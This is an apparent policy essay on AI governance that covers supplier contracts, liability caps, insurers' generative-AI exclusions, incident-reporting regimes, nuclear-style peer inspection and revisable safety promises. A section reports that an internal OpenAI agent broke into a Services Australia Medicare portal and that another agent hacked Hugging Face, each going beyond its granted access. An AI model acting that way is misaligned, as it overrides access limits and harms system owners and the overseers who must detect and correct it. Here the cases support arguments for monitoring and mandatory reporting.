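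The memorandum has changed some behaviour, mostly in small ways, but it might have more effect through suppliers. Veterans Affairs runs the largest hospital system in the United States, so a supplier has good reason to carry out a test the department requires, and can show the results to other hospitals at little extra cost.

Electronic health records are better evidence that public money can shape a technology. A 2009 law paid American hospitals to adopt certified systems and later cut payments to those that did not. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. But the early certification rules did little to make different suppliers' systems exchange records. Congress did not act against suppliers and hospitals that obstructed the exchange of records until 2016, when nearly every hospital had already bought its system.

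The first contracts for AI should include the conditions that are hardest to add later. OMB does some of this in its memorandum on buying AI, where it tells agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, for instance by securing the right to move their data. A hospital could also insist on notice of model changes, access to logs and a period of support if it leaves. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, and much less once its staff cannot manage without the product.

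### Who pays when a supplier's model fails

Suppose a hospital uses a dosing program that one company supplies and that runs on another company's language model. The program recommends ten times the right dose, and a nurse gives it. The patient would normally sue the hospital for negligence. The hospital could try to recover any damages it pays from the program's supplier, and the supplier from the model's developer, but their contracts may limit how much each can claim.

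Such a limit can remove the supplier's financial reason to prevent errors. Suppose 100 hospitals each pay the supplier $200,000 a year, and each has a 1% yearly chance of an error that costs $5 million. The expected loss across all the hospitals is $5 million a year. The supplier could prevent the errors by spending $1 million a year on better testing. But if the contracts cap its liability at one year's fee, it expects to pay only $200,000 a year in claims, so the testing would cost it more than it saves. If the supplier had to pay for all the damage, the testing would save it a net $4 million a year.

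The law already exposes some suppliers more than others. In the United States, the Supreme Court has held that FDA premarket approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's safety, but that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't. Nearly all authorised AI devices were authorised through the 510(k) route, so their makers remain open to such suits. American courts have not fully settled when software counts as a product, which matters because someone injured by a defective product may not need to prove that its maker was careless. In the European Union, a 2024 directive applies product liability rules to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. It also allows a court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The draft SAFE AI Act would extend American developers' liability too.

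Utilities are harder to sue. During the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant named Julius Strauss fell on a dark staircase in his apartment building. New York's highest court ruled in 1985 that he could not sue the electricity company, Con Edison, over the fall, because his landlord was the customer for the building's common areas. The court wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable limits, even though a jury in another case had already found Con Edison grossly negligent. A power company whose AI causes a blackout might therefore pay only a small part of the cost to the public.

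The evidence that liability makes services safer is mixed. In 2020, Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of American medical malpractice and found that, in most of them, a greater risk of being sued was not associated with better care. Suppliers might respond more strongly than doctors, since one fix can prevent errors for every customer. But the threat of a lawsuit has little extra effect once the possible damage exceeds a company's assets, because a supplier with $50 million loses the same amount whether its product causes $50 million of harm or $5 billion.

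Uncertainty about who pays for losses can lead to too much adoption or too little. A hospital that expects to bear the whole loss may avoid a program that would save lives, while one that wrongly assumes its supplier will pay may adopt a dangerous program too readily. Legislators can reduce both errors by settling who pays before organisations sign long contracts based on different assumptions.

### Insurance without a loss history

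An insurer can turn the distant risk of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. It can charge less to cover a safer system, or refuse to cover an organisation that lacks a basic safeguard. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, for example, cyber insurers raised their prices, and many stopped covering companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

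In 2026 many insurers were more interested in avoiding AI losses than in pricing them. In January Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy (Carrier Management, 2026). Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

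*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that would include language models, since it covers any model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Suppose a water company's AI adviser, built on a language model, recommends too much chlorine, an operator follows the advice, and customers fall ill. Under the broadest exclusion, the company could have to pay the resulting claims itself. The definition might not cover an older program that only forecasts demand, though lawyers could argue over whether a forecast is a "response".

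Many insurance policies still do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that this silence could lead to disputed claims and that the market had no clear standard. A company may therefore have cover it has not paid for, or learn after an accident that it lacks cover it thought it had. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked theirs. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers earn money by arranging cover, but Doyle's concern is reasonable because so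 much ordinary business involves AI.

Insurers also have reasons for caution, because the claims so far, however numerous, involve the wrong kinds of harm to help them much in estimating how often a dosing program will injure a patient. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) described a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which organisations that merely use AI barely appeared. Carrier Management cited a separate study by the broker Gallagher, which found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025, with patent, copyright and privacy-related claims prominent among them.

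The table shows how slowly insurers could arrive at a useful price if each serious claim costs $5 million. A hospital-year is one hospital using the program for one year. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Hospital-years observed | Claims | Plausible yearly claim rate | Expected claims cost per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 3% | $0 to $150,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | $24,000 to $92,000 |
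| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | $41,000 to $61,000 |

With only 100 hospital-years of data, an insurer that charges $50,000 might be collecting far too much or only a third of what it needs. Old claims, like old test records, also become much less useful whenever the supplier replaces the model.

When many customers use the same model, a single fault can also cause claims from all of them at once. If 1,000 insured hospitals each have an independent 1% chance per year of a $5 million claim, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $50 million, and will very rarely see more than 20. If the hospitals all use one model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update harms a patient in every hospital, the average yearly loss is still $50 million, but the bad year costs $5 billion and could bankrupt the insurer. To offer this cover safely, the insurer would need to limit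 how many customers rely on the same model, or pass the largest losses to other insurers or the government.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government policies to help an AI insurance market develop, and sees such insurance as a way to speed up adoption. A lawyer told Carrier Management that some insurers may also decide to charge extra to cover the risk, because customers dislike policies with large gaps. These insurers could ask for existing evidence, such as test results and a working fallback, without waiting for enough claims to calculate an exact price.

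Unlike most of these levers, insurance tends to become more effective as a technology spreads and claims accumulate. In an encouraging example from anaesthesia, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on closed malpractice claims in the mid-1980s. Many of the deaths and brain injuries involved breathing problems that better monitoring could have revealed. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and some insurers cut premiums for doctors who followed them. But doctors had been giving anaesthetics for well over a century by then. For AI, collecting reports of failures that never lead to a claim would be a faster way to learn.

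### A duty to report incidents

Aviation shows the danger of not sharing incident reports. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about it. In 1976 the United States opened a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that allows all airlines to learn from a near miss at one of them.

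Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a compulsory system for the most capable AI models. It would work as follows:

1. Before releasing a model to the public, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Each claim needs evidence. For example, a trial might show that novices who use the model are no better at finding software vulnerabilities than novices who don't.
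2. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that case, even if nobody has been harmed.
3. The developer must tell a designated government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The first report describes what happened, its effects and what the developer has done about it.
4. If necessary, the agency coordinates the response, for instance by warning a power company that it is under attack.
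5. Once the danger is over, the agency can investigate the cause. It can demand documents and logs and test the model itself.
6. The agency can require changes to safety practices at every developer with the same weakness.

Ortega took these steps from nuclear power, aviation and biological research. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an event, depending on its severity, and many of the events they report are only potentially dangerous. In 2024 one operator notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a building meant to contain radiation had been out of order for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

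Linking incidents to written claims means a developer's staff don't have to guess during an emergency whether an event "could plausibly" lead to a disaster, which is the test in the OECD's definition. But it also gives the developer a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggested that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would help, but it would also make the system more like licensing.

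California already has a narrower reporting duty. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that broke into a power company's network and did no damage might therefore go unreported, although other power companies would want to know about it.

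### What a duty would have changed in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. When the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a portal run by another, Services Australia, for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and that the government said no personal information had been accessed. The direct harm was small, but the agent had found a way to run instructions on a government server without a password.

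The timeline comes from emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls a day later than in American accounts.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
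| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies have been told | 92 |

A 24-hour reporting duty would have required OpenAI to tell the government by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. Anyone else who found the vulnerability could have used it during those weeks. But Ortega's proposal would not have applied, because it covers only models released to the public. Ortega noted that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally, and the Medicare breach is a strong argument for requiring them to do so.

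A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach. It found the breach through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI was also slow to notice when another of its agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Developers should therefore be required to monitor their agents as well as report incidents. Otherwise, those who monitor less carefully will find fewer incidents to report.

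The government also needs someone to receive the report. OpenAI emailed an address meant for public tips, where the message sat for about a day and a half. The report took more than a week to reach the people responsible for national decisions. Ortega's proposal includes named contacts and a telephone line or mailbox that someone monitors day and night. These would cost little compared with an investigation.

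The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with fixed deadlines. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that an OpenAI executive apologised to Australian MPs in October and said the company had made such reporting immediate.

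The government announced in November that it would create an AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies that do not report cyber incidents rapidly. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government's advisers also suggested a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. That crime could discourage companies from reporting incidents if they fear the reports will be used to prosecute them. The United States addresses this problem in aviation by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations, while still punishing crimes and deliberate violations. Australia could similarly reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment and recklessness.

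Incident reporting is easiest to introduce while a technology is new. Developers have fewer customers to trace after each incident, and early reports reach organisations that have not yet decided how much authority to give their AI. Anonymised reports could also give insurers some of the evidence they lack.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American nuclear operators had good reason to fear that one more badly run plant could end their industry. A presidential commission told them to set and police their own standards of excellence. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

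INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of its members work at other plants, so they know what good practice looks like and can take ideas back to their own plants. The team watches crews at work and grades the plant. INPO keeps its detailed reports private, which encourages staff to speak openly. But chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, and few want to explain a bad grade to their peers.

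Insurance added a financial penalty to this embarrassment. The owner of Three Mile Island had $300 million of property insurance for a clean-up that cost about $1 billion. Reactor operators then built up their own mutual insurance, and the insurer they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry about $1 billion of property insurance, so an operator that left INPO could have trouble keeping its licence. Operators also share the cost of harm to the public. If an accident exhausts the first layer of liability insurance, every owner can owe roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened.

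At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO complained about poor management for years without much success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure was evidently much more effective when a regulator backed it. Across the industry, automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the regulator was also demanding improvements. Neither INPO nor the regulator prevented acid from eating a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, Ohio, which workers discovered in 2002.

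After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which had no such penalties. American members promised to follow common safety and environmental principles, but for years nobody outside a company had to check that it did. King and Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly.

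Among AI users, power and water companies are best placed to copy INPO. Most have local monopolies, so they lose no customers by showing a neighbour how their AI failed. American energy utilities already own a mutual insurer, AEGIS, which could offer better terms to a company whose peers had watched it run a shift without AI. This could start before any accident, because it needs only a modest inspection programme and an insurer's consent. Banks and hospitals compete more, but they could share reports on products they buy from the same supplier.

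AI developers would find peer inspection harder than nuclear operators do under the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They are rivals that guard the details of their models, and an agreement among them to delay a product might break competition law. They also have no equivalent of the nuclear operators' insurer. Yet a few companies make nearly all the frontier models, and a disaster at one could bring severe restrictions on the others. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, so peer inspection is at least possible. To be as effective as INPO's, it would need some penalty for a bad result. Large customers could supply one by refusing to buy from a developer that its peers had not inspected.

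### Promises that a company can withdraw

Without such a penalty, the public depends on each developer's own promises. Anthropic's record in 2026 is a useful test of such promises because the company has long presented itself as unusually careful. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the aim was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

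Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, then slowed down nine months later without having promised to. The delay is evidence that a company can voluntarily accept some disadvantage, even while its rivals carry on. It is weak evidence that the same company would stop for a year, which would harm it far more. Outsiders could not have relied on the original promise, because Anthropic was free to rewrite it.

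California's SB 53 makes AI developers' safety promises slightly more enforceable. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million each time a large developer fails to follow its published safety framework. But the developer may change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law deters companies from quietly ignoring their own rules, though it also gives cautious companies some reason to promise less.

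A customer can get a firmer commitment from a developer than the public can, because the developer cannot drop the terms of a contract by revising a policy on its website. A hospital's contract, for example, could require the developer to keep the tested version of a model available for a year and to report any serious fault within a day.
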